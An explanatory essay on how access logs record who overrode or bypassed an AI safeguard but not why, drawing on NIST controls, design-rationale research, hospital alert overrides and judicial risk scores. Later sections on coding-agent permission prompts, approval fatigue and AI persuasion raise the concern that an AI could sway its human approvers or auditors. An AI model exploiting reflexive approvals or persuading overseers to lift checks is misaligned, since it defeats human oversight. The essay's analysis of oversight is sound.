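# Access logs and the missing reasons for human overrides of AI systems

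## What does an access log record, and what does it leave out?

An access log is an automatic record of who did what to a system, and when. Most important computer systems keep one, including commercial AI systems. People tend to read these logs only after something has gone wrong. With AI, the cause may be a person's decision to override the system's recommendation or switch off a filter that kept it from helping with something dangerous. The log gives investigators a name, an action and a time. It seldom shows why the person agreed to it, what they had heard beforehand, or who had argued for it.

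The nearest official term is *audit log*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as a chronological record of system activities, including the accesses and operations in a given period. An *audit trail* is the ordered set of logs and other records that someone can later use to check a sequence of events. NIST's glossary gives both a narrow definition of *audit trail*, as a record of who accessed a system and what they did there, and a broader one, as a record that should let a reader reconstruct the activities "surrounding or leading to" an event from beginning to end. One wording of the broader definition specifies a record of *system* activities, so it excludes a spoken conversation before a decision, even if that conversation led to the decision.

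"Override" covers two kinds of decision. In an output override, a person disregards, changes or reverses what an AI system recommended or did, as when a doctor dismisses a drug warning. In a safeguard bypass, a person switches off, skips or relaxes a control on an AI system, such as a filter, a safety review or a permission limit. An output override usually concerns one case, and the designers may have hoped the doctor would use her judgement in this way. A bypass can change what the system will do for everyone who uses it, until somebody restores the control.

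Different kinds of override also leave different traces. Software can easily log someone switching off a filter, because that changes a setting. Skipping a safety review may leave just a missing record, which people will notice only if they know a review was due. An output override can be invisible in the log. If a loan officer reads the AI system's score, thinks it is wrong and lends anyway, the log will show an ordinary loan unless the software compares the score with the decision.

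The approver is the person whose authority the system or policy requires before an override or bypass takes effect. The recorded rationale is the reasons someone wrote down for a decision, in a record that others can later inspect. A system can have an approver for every bypass without having a recorded rationale for any of them.

### The six items

What belongs in a log entry is not left to taste. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a long catalogue of safeguards whose current edition dates from 2020, includes a control on exactly this point. Its number is AU-3, and it requires each audit record to establish six things:

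1. the type of event
2. when it happened
3. where it happened
4. its source
5. its outcome
6. the identity of the people, processes or objects involved

Under AU-3, NIST explains, a record contains items such as event descriptions, time stamps, source and destination addresses, success or failure indicators, user or process identifiers, and filenames. None of these six items gives the reason for an action. The list is still current, as the only change to AU-3 in NIST's August 2025 update of the catalogue was to its cross-references. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* page, part of the university's own set of controls, has a review date of 25 August 2026 and repeats the six items word for word.

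Access logs omit the reason for an approval because of what engineers mean by an event. NIST defines one as "an observable occurrence in a system". That definition covers a manager's click on an approve button but not the reason for it. The neighbouring control on event logging, AU-2, requires the organisation to explain why the event types it has chosen to log will be adequate for investigating incidents afterwards, but it does not require anyone to justify the approval.

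An optional extension of AU-3 lets organisations add fields, and one of these could record a reason. NIST's own examples are more technical, such as which access rule the system applied or which individual was using a shared account. NIST also advises that organisations may want to limit the extra fields to what an audit explicitly needs, because surplus information can mislead, make useful entries harder to find or intrude on people's privacy. These concerns are reasonable, and a free-text note about who persuaded whom to do something could raise all three, so the missing reason isn't simply carelessness.

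The catalogue has a control for overriding automated access controls, AC-3(10), which it calls "audited override". Organisations decide beforehand which roles may use it and under what conditions, and NIST gives a threat to human life as an example. For the record of an override, NIST refers back to the ordinary logging controls, so the minimum entry has the same six items as the entry for a password change. If the policy permits an override only when a life is in danger, using it amounts to a claim that a life was in danger. But the six items do not include which condition the person relied on, or the facts behind it.

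A purpose field has precedent. NIST describes chain of custody as tracking evidence from hand to hand by recording each person who handled it, the date and time, and the purpose of the transfer.

### A filter switched off at 18:42

The following case is invented. An engineer at an AI company wants to run a test, and the misuse filter (the component that blocks requests for help with harmful acts) gets in her way. She files a request to switch it off. A few minutes later a product lead phones the engineer's manager. They talk, they hang up, and at 18:42 the manager approves the request. The access log then holds three entries:

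```
2026-03-12 18:31:07  CHANGE_REQUESTED  system=chat-eu-1  setting=misuse_filter
                     value=off  from=10.4.7.21  user=engineer_417  result=pending
2026-03-12 18:42:15  CHANGE_APPROVED   system=chat-eu-1  setting=misuse_filter
                     value=off  from=10.4.9.3   user=manager_052   result=success
2026-03-12 18:42:16  SETTING_CHANGED   system=chat-eu-1  setting=misuse_filter
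                     value=off  from=10.4.0.2   user=deploy_svc    result=success
```

This is a good log by the standard of AU-3. Each entry has an event type, a time, a place (the system called chat-eu-1), a source address, an outcome and an identity. A reader can tell that the engineer's account filed the request, that the manager's account approved it eleven minutes later, and that the filter switched off a second after that. If someone misused the system at 18:50, a reader can check the log to see whether the filter was on.

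Here is what the same reader cannot establish:

- Who asked, in the sense that matters. The engineer's account filed the request, but the test may have been her own idea or an instruction from the product lead.
- Who pressed for it. The product lead never touched the system and so appears nowhere. AU-3 does call for the identity of individuals "associated with the event", which on a generous reading includes the product lead, but the software has no means of knowing that there was one.
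- What evidence the manager saw. It could have been a written risk assessment, or only the product lead's word that the test was harmless.
- Who objected. A colleague on the safety team may have argued against the test at lunch. An objection that changes no setting produces no entry.
- Which alternatives they considered, such as running the test on an isolated copy of the system, or relaxing the filter for the engineer's account alone.
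- When the bypass should end. A later entry will show when somebody switched the filter back on. It will not show when somebody ought to have, so a bypass meant for an hour and one meant for a month look identical for the first hour.

Even the words "for a test" are missing. They were in the engineer's head, and perhaps in a message to a colleague.

Suppose the phone call could have gone two ways. In one, the manager asks what could go wrong, learns that no customer can reach chat-eu-1 that evening, and makes the product lead promise to have the filter back on by eight. In the other, the product lead mentions that the launch is tomorrow and that the vice-president is getting impatient, and the manager gives in. Most people would judge the manager very differently in the two cases, but the three log entries would be identical, including their timestamps.

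### Five things a record might hold

It helps to split "what happened" into layers, because software has a different grip on each.

| Layer | In the invented example | Can software observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| The act | The filter went off at 18:42:16 | Yes |
| The authority for it | The manager's role permits approval of such changes | Partly: it can check the role, and any rule that someone has written into the system |
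| The stated reason | "Needed for a test", if anyone had typed it | Only once a person states it, and then only the words |
| The evidence and people that influenced the approver | The phone call, and whatever the product lead said | Only what passes through a system that keeps records |
| The actual motive | Confidence that the test was safe, or fear of delaying the launch | No |

Software can't always verify that someone had the authority to approve a change. It can confirm that manager_052 belongs to the group of accounts that may approve filter changes, but whether company policy allowed this particular change, on a system that customers use, may depend on a document that nobody has turned into code.

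Influence leaves traces in logs, but they contain little detail. NIST mentions internet telephony among the activities that an organisation might log and review, so the company's phone system may well have a record that the product lead and the manager spoke for six minutes. That record would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether they discussed the filter. Similarly, a document system can show that the manager opened a risk assessment at 18:40, but not how much of it she read.

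A stated reason can differ from a motive without anyone lying. The manager might type "needed for a test", which is true, even though she acted because of the launch date. Software can store her sentence indefinitely without recording her motive, and a reviewer who treats the two as the same will read too much into the sentence. The manager herself may not fully know her motive.

Stronger security controls mostly strengthen the entries at the top of the table. Dual authorisation, which NIST also calls two-person control, requires two people to approve a command before it runs. In the example, it would add a second name to the log, and the product lead might have a second person to phone. Non-repudiation aims to provide "irrefutable evidence" that a particular person performed an action, for instance through a digital signature, and NIST includes approvals among the actions it can cover. The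 manager could then not plausibly deny approving the change, but she could still give any reason for it.

The session audit, NIST's most intrusive tool, can record keystrokes and the content of what a user does on screen. It would capture more of what influenced the manager, at least whatever the manager typed or read. But NIST expects organisations to use it with legal advice and under well-defined circumstances, such as suspicion of a particular person. A routine approval on a Thursday evening would not normally qualify, and even a session audit might miss the phone call.

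*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) observes that the tools developers use to track model versions often omit who approved a change, under what conditions and why. It proposes a record that would join approvals and waivers to the technical history.

### Why a name and a time fall short of accountability

Companies often say that logging keeps people accountable, and in one established sense it does. In computer security, NIST defines accountability as the property that an entity's actions "may be traced uniquely to that entity". The three log entries meet that definition because they trace the approval to one account and, if the manager guards her password, to one person.

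Political scientists use "accountability" in a more demanding sense. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is whoever is entitled to the explanation, such as a superior, a parliament, a court or an audit office. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition isn't limited to them. In the invented case, the actor is the manager, and the forum might be the company's safety committee or, if the test ended badly, a regulator.

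Bovens divides the process into three stages. First, the actor informs the forum about the conduct, which after a failure usually includes explaining and justifying it. Then the forum questions the actor about whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgment, and good or bad consequences may follow. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later account of the same steps, describes the first as a "reason-giving requirement".

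The log supplies part of the first stage by giving the committee facts about the conduct and a person to summon. It contains no explanation or justification, so the committee can see that the manager approved, but not whether she approved sensibly. Bovens makes a similar point about transparency, which people often treat as a synonym for accountability. He argues that open information may be a precondition for accountability but does not by itself involve scrutiny by any particular forum. A company could publish its entire access log without anyone having to justify anything.

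Bovens, following the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, traces the word "accountability" to Norman England, where in 1085 William I required property holders to give a count of what they owned. An access log provides roughly that kind of accountability, in the form of a count.

One reasonable objection is that the log needs to provide only the manager's name and the time. Accountability in Bovens's sense is retrospective. Actors answer to a forum after the fact, and his definition doesn't require the manager to write down her reasons at 18:42. If the log identifies her, the committee can call her in the following week and ask for them, which is how accountability has usually worked.

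The objection is right about the definition. Accountability is still possible without a recorded rationale, and a log that leads to the right person is valuable. But a week later, the committee gets an after-the-fact reason, meaning one first given after someone has questioned the decision or its outcome is known. By then the manager knows how the test turned out and what the committee is likely to hold against her. She may remember the call imperfectly, or remember it as the first version when it was the second. The committee can question her, as Bovens requires, but to test her answers it needs a record from before the outcome, and the log records only the minute she approved. The product lead could help check her account if she mentions the call.

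## Why is the persuasion behind an approval rarely recorded?

In the invented case, the phone call decided the outcome, but no log entry mentions it because software writes log entries when it enforces a control. The system that holds the filter's setting has to accept or refuse each change, so it checks the account's role, acts, and records what it did. The product lead didn't need any system's permission to phone the manager, so no control triggered a log entry.

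Persuasion also tends to happen before anyone files a request. The people whose opinion counts may have already agreed on the answer over lunch, which makes the request a formality.

Some of the argument for an approval is written down, but outside the access log. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot has given a customer bad mortgage advice, and whose reviewers need to know who approved the version in use that day. In many current deployments, they write, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, the logs of the software that releases new code, configuration files and email threads. They give no figures, but the claim is plausible. The argument itself is most likely to be in the email threads, and the log entry need not refer to them.

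### One click for five people

Suppose five people discuss for half an hour whether to turn off the filter. Three are in favour, one is against, and one will agree only if the filter is back on by eight. The approval screen accepts one user account and one of two answers, and the manager clicks "approve". The log records neither the objection nor the condition, so the entry is the same as if everyone had agreed.

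The person who clicks may not have made the decision, either. If the vice-president had made it that afternoon, the log would still show the manager's name.

There are decent reasons for approval steps to record only a decision and one approver's name. A control needs a definite answer before it can let a change through, and naming one approver keeps people from assuming that someone else is checking. But anyone who later wants to know what was discussed has to search the emails, chats and call records from around the time of the approval, if they still exist.

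### Records that expire separately

Organisations usually delete records after a set time, the retention period, and the period often depends on the system that holds the record and not on the decision the record concerns. Here are some invented periods for the invented company:

| Record of the 12 March approval | Kept for | Expires | What goes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 30 days | 11 April 2026 | The engineer telling a colleague that she needs the filter off for a test |
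| Phone system's call record | 90 days | 10 June 2026 | The fact that the product lead rang the manager |
| Access log | 1 year | 12 March 2027 | The three entries |
| Request ticket | 2 years | 12 March 2028 | The engineer's original request |

If a complaint arrives in July, the log is intact but every trace of the call is gone, even though nobody hid anything. The reviewer also can't tell whether nobody objected or somebody objected in a chat message that the chat system deleted in April.

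In practice, access logs can be lost before other evidence. *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* is a Help Net Security interview with Brandy Wityak, who handles complex cases at the security company LevelBlue. ("Shadow AI" is staff using AI tools that their employer has not approved.) She says that firewall records of connections to AI platforms are likely to disappear first, often before her team arrives. On numerous occasions, she says, a client has taken three days to report that it can't find its logs or never stored them. This is one practitioner's experience, without counts, and her company sells help with this problem. Still, it suggests that a reviewer may sometimes have the emails arguing for a bypass but no reliable record of when the bypass began.

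Keeping everything forever would fix the mismatch but create privacy and legal problems. Workplace chats often include gossip and messages about illness or job applications, and European data protection law bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

### What happened when people tried to record reasons

An obvious remedy is to have people write the argument down while they are having it. Researchers in software engineering and design have tried this for decades, under the name *design rationale*, meaning the reasons behind the decisions in a design. The starting point was IBIS, the issue-based information system that Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed in 1970. IBIS breaks a discussion into issues (the questions at stake), positions (possible answers) and arguments for or against each position. An IBIS record of the filter decision might look like this:

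```
ISSUE     Should the misuse filter on chat-eu-1 go off tonight?
  POSITION  Switch it off for everyone
    FOR       The test can run before tomorrow's launch
    AGAINST   Anyone on the system could ask for harmful help
  POSITION  Relax it for the engineer's account only
    FOR       Nobody else gains anything
    AGAINST   Nobody has tried this setting before
  POSITION  Run the test on an isolated copy
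    FOR       No customer can reach it
    AGAINST   The copy takes a day to set up
```

This record contains most of what the access log lacked, including the alternatives and the objections. With the speakers' names added, it would be close to what an investigator wants.

In the late 1980s Jeff Conklin and others turned IBIS into software called gIBIS, which displayed a discussion as a network of linked icons. A related notation, QOC, used questions, options and criteria. Proponents hoped that designers would record their deliberations during the meeting itself, leaving a kind of group memory for whoever maintained the system years later.

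Tools for recording the arguments behind decisions were not widely adopted. In *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale* (2005), Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues, who had helped create gIBIS and QOC, describe an industrial trial of gIBIS as a "limited success". The trial encouraged Conklin and colleagues to launch a commercial product, QuestMap, which had long-term industrial use in a few isolated cases before market pressures ended it. A 1994 survey had found rather weak evidence that such tools were usable or useful, given the effort that had gone into building them. I take the group's admission seriously because they were still developing a successor, Compendium, and had every motive to present the history favourably.

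One reason is the mental effort of recording arguments as people make them. A laboratory study of software designers learning QOC on paper found that they had to juggle four tasks: separating ideas that had arrived bundled together, classifying each as a question, an option or a criterion, giving it a short and meaningful label, and linking it to the rest. "It's only for an hour, and we launch tomorrow" already contains two arguments, which the note-taker has to separate while the conversation moves on. Eight to Late (2011), a practitioner's blog, reports that colleagues liked IBIS, and some learned the notation and tried it in their own meetings, but most gave up after a session or two. One of them found it "too hard to build a coherent map on the fly" while following the discussion.

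Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall generalise the point in *Formality Considered Harmful*, drawing on their experience with many kinds of interactive system. They trace a range of unexpected difficulties to users who are unwilling or unable to make structure, content or procedures explicit. These users reject the formal scheme or work around it. An approver who types "as discussed" into a compulsory box would be an example.

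The other problem was who benefits. Buckingham Shum and colleagues credit the computer scientist Jonathan Grudin with the rule that a shared system fails when some people do the work and others get the value. They add that no designer will write good rationale purely for an unknown person with an unknown task at some unknown future date, so the writer also has to get something out of it now.

In *Facilitated Hypertext for Collective Sensemaking*, Conklin and his co-authors put more weight on skill. They attribute the tools' failure to the difficulty of spreading "hypertext literacy" in real workplaces, and propose that a trained facilitator draw the map for the group. That could work for a planned design meeting, but not for a six-minute phone call at half past six in the evening.

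The difficulty of the notation mostly doesn't carry over to approvals, because an approver can explain why the filter can be turned off in one honest sentence, without icons. The incentive problem does carry over, and it gets worse, because a design rationale would later be read by a colleague who needed help with the software, while a bypass approval may be read by someone trying to establish that the approver was at fault.

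### Writing for a hostile reader

Some of Wityak's clients documented that they needed a certain control but never put it in place, and those records counted against them with regulators and affected their insurance cover. An employee who knows of such a case has a good reason to phone instead of emailing. Some companies have gone further. Google let employees' chats delete automatically while it faced litigation, and US regulators have fined financial firms whose staff did business over private messaging apps.

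Recording less can be reasonable, because people may hold back if they expect their words to be disclosed. Many legal systems recognise *privilege*, which lets a client keep confidential what she and her lawyer said to each other for the purpose of legal advice. It is meant to stop clients from telling their lawyers less and getting worse advice. Something similar applies to frank advice among colleagues. The safety engineer who objects at lunch may have only a half-formed worry, as early warnings often are. If she expects her words to be read out in court two years later, she may soften the warning or keep it to herself. Requiring every objection to be recorded could then mean that the manager hears fewer objections and makes a worse decision.

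But this argument covers less than companies might like. A product lead pressing for a launch date is not giving legal advice. And the need for frank discussion is mainly a reason to shield the people who raise doubts, which a company can do while still requiring the approver to state her reasons for the final decision.

Wityak advises better handling of what people write down, "not less writing". If a company decides to leave a risk alone for now, it should record why, what protects it in the meantime and when it will look again. She considers such a record defensible, unlike one of a risk that somebody flagged and everybody forgot.

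That is sound advice for a company with a decent reason. In the first version of the phone call, the manager checked that no customer could reach the system, so she would lose nothing by writing that down. In the second, she would truthfully have to write "the vice-president was getting impatient". People have more incentive to leave the box empty or write something blander when their reason is weak, so the approvals that investigators most need explained are the most likely to lack an honest explanation.

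### The fiftieth prompt

An approval may also lack a recorded reason because the approver never had one. When requests are frequent, approving can become a habit.

The best recent figures come from AI coding agents, which write and run code on a user's behalf. Many of them show a permission prompt before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of those prompts, but gives no sample or period for the figure. The figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic concedes that most of the commands were probably safe, and a careful user would approve nearly all of them too.

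In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the other 910 approved it.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The decline is consistent with approval becoming a reflex, although the testers who sat through fifty prompts may have differed from the rest. But habit can't fully explain the approvals, because more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even near the start. The testers were also working on someone else's code, so they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic published the results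 to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in human review looking poor.

Users behave quite differently when the agent presents plans for whole pieces of work, rejecting 39% of them. The gap suggests that the same people do exercise judgement when requests are rarer and the stakes are clear, although some rejections will be matters of taste and a plan is easier to argue with than a cryptic command.

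Many users also turn off the permission questions. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point either used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. This is a safeguard bypass in the sense used here, and it leaves few human decisions to record, since a single click may be the only one behind every command the agent runs that week.

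If the software records when the prompt appeared and when the user clicked, the interval can give some indication of how much thought went into an approval, but a long interval may only mean that the user was doing something else.

### When the persuader is an AI system

An agent that asks for permission often gives reasons for the request. The requester and the persuader are then the same piece of software, and everything it wrote may be on file. A reviewer could read all of the agent's persuasion, which was missing in the invented case, but would still find only a click from the approver.

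The best evidence on how persuasive such text can be comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a group based mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

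The AI systems beat every group of humans, leading ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Coaching with the AI system that had beaten them narrowed the gap to about four points. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI system to messages of roughly human length and speed.

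In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised donations by 6.6% of the bonus, and the AI system raised them by 21.3%.

The paper did not test approvals at work. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, the donation was at most a pound, and the authors warn that the advantage may not hold against people the audience knows and trusts. A manager has a job to protect and may have had years to learn which colleagues exaggerate. The paper raises the concern that an AI system with the wrong objectives could sway the people who audit it, but does not report this as a finding.

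Even a complete transcript explains little about why someone was persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues had every message. An unconstrained AI system made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the number of claims correlated closely with how far people's opinions moved. But the researchers say their data can't settle why. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a person cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The researchers could measure persuasion only because they had asked for people's opinions beforehand and had a control group, neither of which an access log has.

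Asking the approver afterwards may not help much. Participants were poor judges of whether their partner had misled them. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. The AI systems' persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. If something similar happens with approvals, a manager questioned months later may no longer hold the opinion she acted on, and may find her decision as puzzling as the reviewers do.

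The company would have the full transcript only if the conversation took place inside a system it controls. If the manager had used her personal account to ask a chatbot whether it was safe to switch off the filter, the company might have only a firewall record of the connection, the kind of log that Wityak expects to disappear first.

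## Do people write useful reasons when software asks for them?

A company that wants to know why its managers approve things can add a reason field, a menu or text box that prompts the user to justify an action. These fields are cheap to build. Hospitals have used them for more than twenty years, and researchers have counted millions of the answers.

The hospital fields are part of prescribing alerts. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn that it interacts with another drug, that the dose is high or that the patient is allergic to it. The doctor can usually proceed anyway, and many systems then ask why. Most of these alerts come from written rules, such as a list of drug pairs that interact, rather than from machine learning. That makes them an imperfect guide to AI systems, because a doctor can look up the rule behind a warning but often can't do the same for a model's score.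 But the situation is close enough to learn from, because a professional is overriding a computer's advice and being asked for a reason.

### Four million overrides in Riyadh

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the largest counts, from two hospitals in Riyadh between June 2015 and December 2017. The software issued 4,446,730 alerts, and users overrode 95.2% of them. Users had to choose from a menu for each override, but one option was "No Overridden Reason Selected".

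Users picked that one for 37.7% of overrides and "Physician Approved Override" for another 43.3%. They entered free text in under 0.5% of cases, and 68% of that text was meaningless characters, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

"Physician Approved Override", one of the options in the menu of reasons, states only who had the authority. If a doctor selected it, the software already had that information. If a pharmacist selected it, the entry added that a doctor had agreed, but not which one or why.

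The menu left users little room to give better reasons. Its other options included "Physician Clinical Judgement", "Physician Addressed" and "Consulted Physician, OK Received". About 61% of all overrides carry a label of this kind, which identifies who made the decision or looked at the alert. No option let a doctor say that the patient had taken both drugs for years, or that the dose was right for her weight. Anyone with a clinical reason had to type it, and only about one override in a thousand included readable text. Some of that text was no more informative than the menu options ("DR DECISOON"). One user did give a reason that a stranger could understand years later, explaining that a patient was struggling with refills due at different times and so had received all the prescriptions that day.

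On the wards, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered. Nearly 80% of all alerts warned of a duplicate drug, and a doctor could trigger several by making up a nine-milligram dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from tablets of different strengths. Few people would write a thoughtful reason for overriding alerts like these, so it would be unfair to blame poor reasons on laziness.

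Two clinical pharmacists checked 307 of the overrides against the patients' records and judged 79% appropriate. The sample took similar numbers from most alert types, so 79% isn't an estimate for all four million. The pharmacists approved of allergy overrides least often, accepting 62% for drug-allergy alerts and 43% for a related type called "new drug allergy". A hospital would most want these overrides explained, but "Physician Approved Override" applies equally to them and to the warfarin tablets.

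### What the menu offers

Doctors elsewhere, who had different options to choose from, gave different reasons. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a hospital where doctors overrode about 92% of interaction alerts. They gave no reason for 13% of the overrides and, like the doctors in Riyadh, rarely typed free text (0.6%). For most of the rest, they made claims about the patient that somebody can check: they would monitor the patient (33%), they would adjust the dose (27%), or the patient had already tolerated the combination (26%).

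The widest survey of menus of override reasons is *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019). It covers a year's data from ten American healthcare organisations, where users overrode 91% of 3.1 million interaction alerts. The organisations offered 177 different reasons in total, and individual menus ranged from three reasons to 100. Half of the 177 had nothing to do with drug interactions. Many hospitals used a single list for every kind of alert, so a doctor warned about an interaction between two drugs could answer "Patient is NOT pregnant". Users chose irrelevant reasons like this 84,911 times, which Wright and colleagues treat as proof that people don't always pick a reason they believe.

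A short menu of reasons doesn't reliably get users to give one. Two of the sites offered three reasons each and made answering optional. Users gave a reason for 82% of overrides at one site and 8% at the other. The study didn't record how the screens looked, so it can't explain the difference.

Requiring a reason doesn't solve the problem either. Two sites required one and got one every time, but earlier studies cited by Wright and colleagues found that users who had to type something often entered a space or random characters. Alsaidan and colleagues recommend that the Riyadh hospital delete its "no reason" option. That would make the data look more complete, but unless the hospital also adds some clinical options, users will probably choose "Physician Approved Override" in many of those cases.

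Some options, such as "Defer to pharmacist", pass the decision to someone else. The software doesn't necessarily tell the pharmacist, so the doctor may think the pharmacist is checking the order while the pharmacist sees an order that a doctor has approved. Even when pharmacists do see the reasons, the reasons are "frequently ambiguous" to them, according to *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* (Russ, Chen and colleagues, 2015).

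### "Will monitor as recommended"

The most common kind of reason in the American data was a promise to monitor the patient or take precautions. It made up about 40% of the reasons given, though only half the sites offered it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports similar promises for a newer blood-pressure alert for people with chronic kidney disease. Users overrode the alert 742 times, and in nearly nine out of ten cases they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

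When a doctor's reason for an override is a promise, nobody can tell at the time whether it is true, but it can be checked later. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) did this in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where doctors had to choose from five reasons. The researchers drew eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and excluded the overrides they considered clinically inappropriate. For the remaining 338, they read the patient's record to see what had happened next.

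| Reason chosen | What the researchers looked for | Borne out by the record |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | The right test, ordered within a set time (three days for one drug, up to 12 weeks for others) | 43 of 121 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | A changed dose, or monitoring if the alert named no dose | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | Enough time on the newer drug for a reaction to show | 63 of 78 (81%) |

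The claim about the past was accurate most often, while the promise that was easiest to make was kept least often. These doctors were the heaviest overriders in the network, so a typical doctor may do better. A missing test also doesn't show that the doctor was lying. She may have meant to order it and forgotten, since the software stored her promise but did nothing with it. But a reviewer who read only the reason field would have believed that 121 patients were being monitored, when 78 of them were not.

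This matters for studies that ask whether overrides were justified. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. For drug interaction alerts alone, the share judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. The studies covered different hospitals and alert types, and each wrote its own criteria, so they don't give a single rate of inappropriate overrides. Reviewers also considered the doctors' stated reasons, checked them against guidelines, and commonly accepted "will monitor as recommended" as a good one. If doctors don't keep two thirds of these promises, some of the overrides judged appropriate weren't.

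At a hospital in Seoul, alerts appear beside the order and request no input, so the software collects no reasons for overrides. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, had a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse use the medical records to judge whether 382 responses were appropriate. They reached a decision in all but six cases. This is limited evidence that the reason field is dispensable, because their independent judgements agreed only to a fair degree (a kappa of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and they settled their differences by discussion. They were also judging whether each decision was medically defensible, which a record can show without showing why the doctor made it.

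The same study found that the log had miscounted overrides. Doctors deleted an order when the alert appeared, which the log recorded as accepting the advice, and then entered the same order again within 48 hours. Of the 182 cases that the log had classed as accepted, at least 155 were overrides. A reason field that opened only when the log registered an override would not have opened for any of them.

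### Alerts from machine learning

There is much less evidence about the reasons people give for overriding machine-learning alerts. Some of these alerts get no reason because staff never acknowledge them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The article attributes this to alert fatigue, workload and the model's false alarms.

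In interviews for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which tested AI support for medical emergencies, clinicians also raised the legal risk of disagreeing with the system, especially if its advice went into the patient's permanent record. A reason field could help these clinicians by letting them record their defence before anyone knows how the patient fared. It could also make them less willing to override, so a hospital that saw fewer overrides after adding one wouldn't know whether its doctors were deciding more carefully or had become afraid to disagree.

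Some other AI tools don't have users make separate decisions that they could explain. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) notes that most commercial writing assistants let users accept suggestions in bulk. The researchers had to build a version for their experiment in which students accepted or rejected each of eight suggestions, and one group also justified every choice in writing. Work on justifications has barely started in medicine. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* lists justifications for overriding high-severity alerts among the remedies that single-site studies have shown to be feasible, but that doesn't show that they work.

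### Judges who depart from a risk score

Judges are used to giving reasons for their decisions as part of their job. Before deciding on bail, many American judges see a risk score, a statistical estimate of whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, and they often override it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, covers one experiment in which judges who saw the recommendations of a widely used score followed them 70% of the time.

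A 2011 Kentucky law made release without a cash payment the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but judges could depart from it by giving a reason. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that bail decisions changed markedly at first, but judges then drifted back towards their old habits, so having to give a reason evidently did not hold them to the default for long. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges departed from the default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with moderate scores. Both studies used case data, which show how judges behaved but not what they wrote.

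Statistics may reveal influences on overrides that no reason field would. *Man and machine* cites work on sentencing by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac in which a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from the algorithm's advice. The review suggests that bias against an out-group may explain the longer sentences for Black defendants. No judge would enter that as a reason, and a biased judge may not know she is biased. She could sincerely write "risk of flight" in every case, and the pattern would appear only when someone compared hundreds of her decisions. The review also cites a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm, so not every departure is a mistake.

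### "Had an abortion, search for female"

Even careless entries can expose misuse. Flock Safety sells cameras that read licence plates, and police forces can search one another's cameras through its network. A search isn't an override, but officers enter a reason for each one in the same sort of box used to record reasons for overrides.

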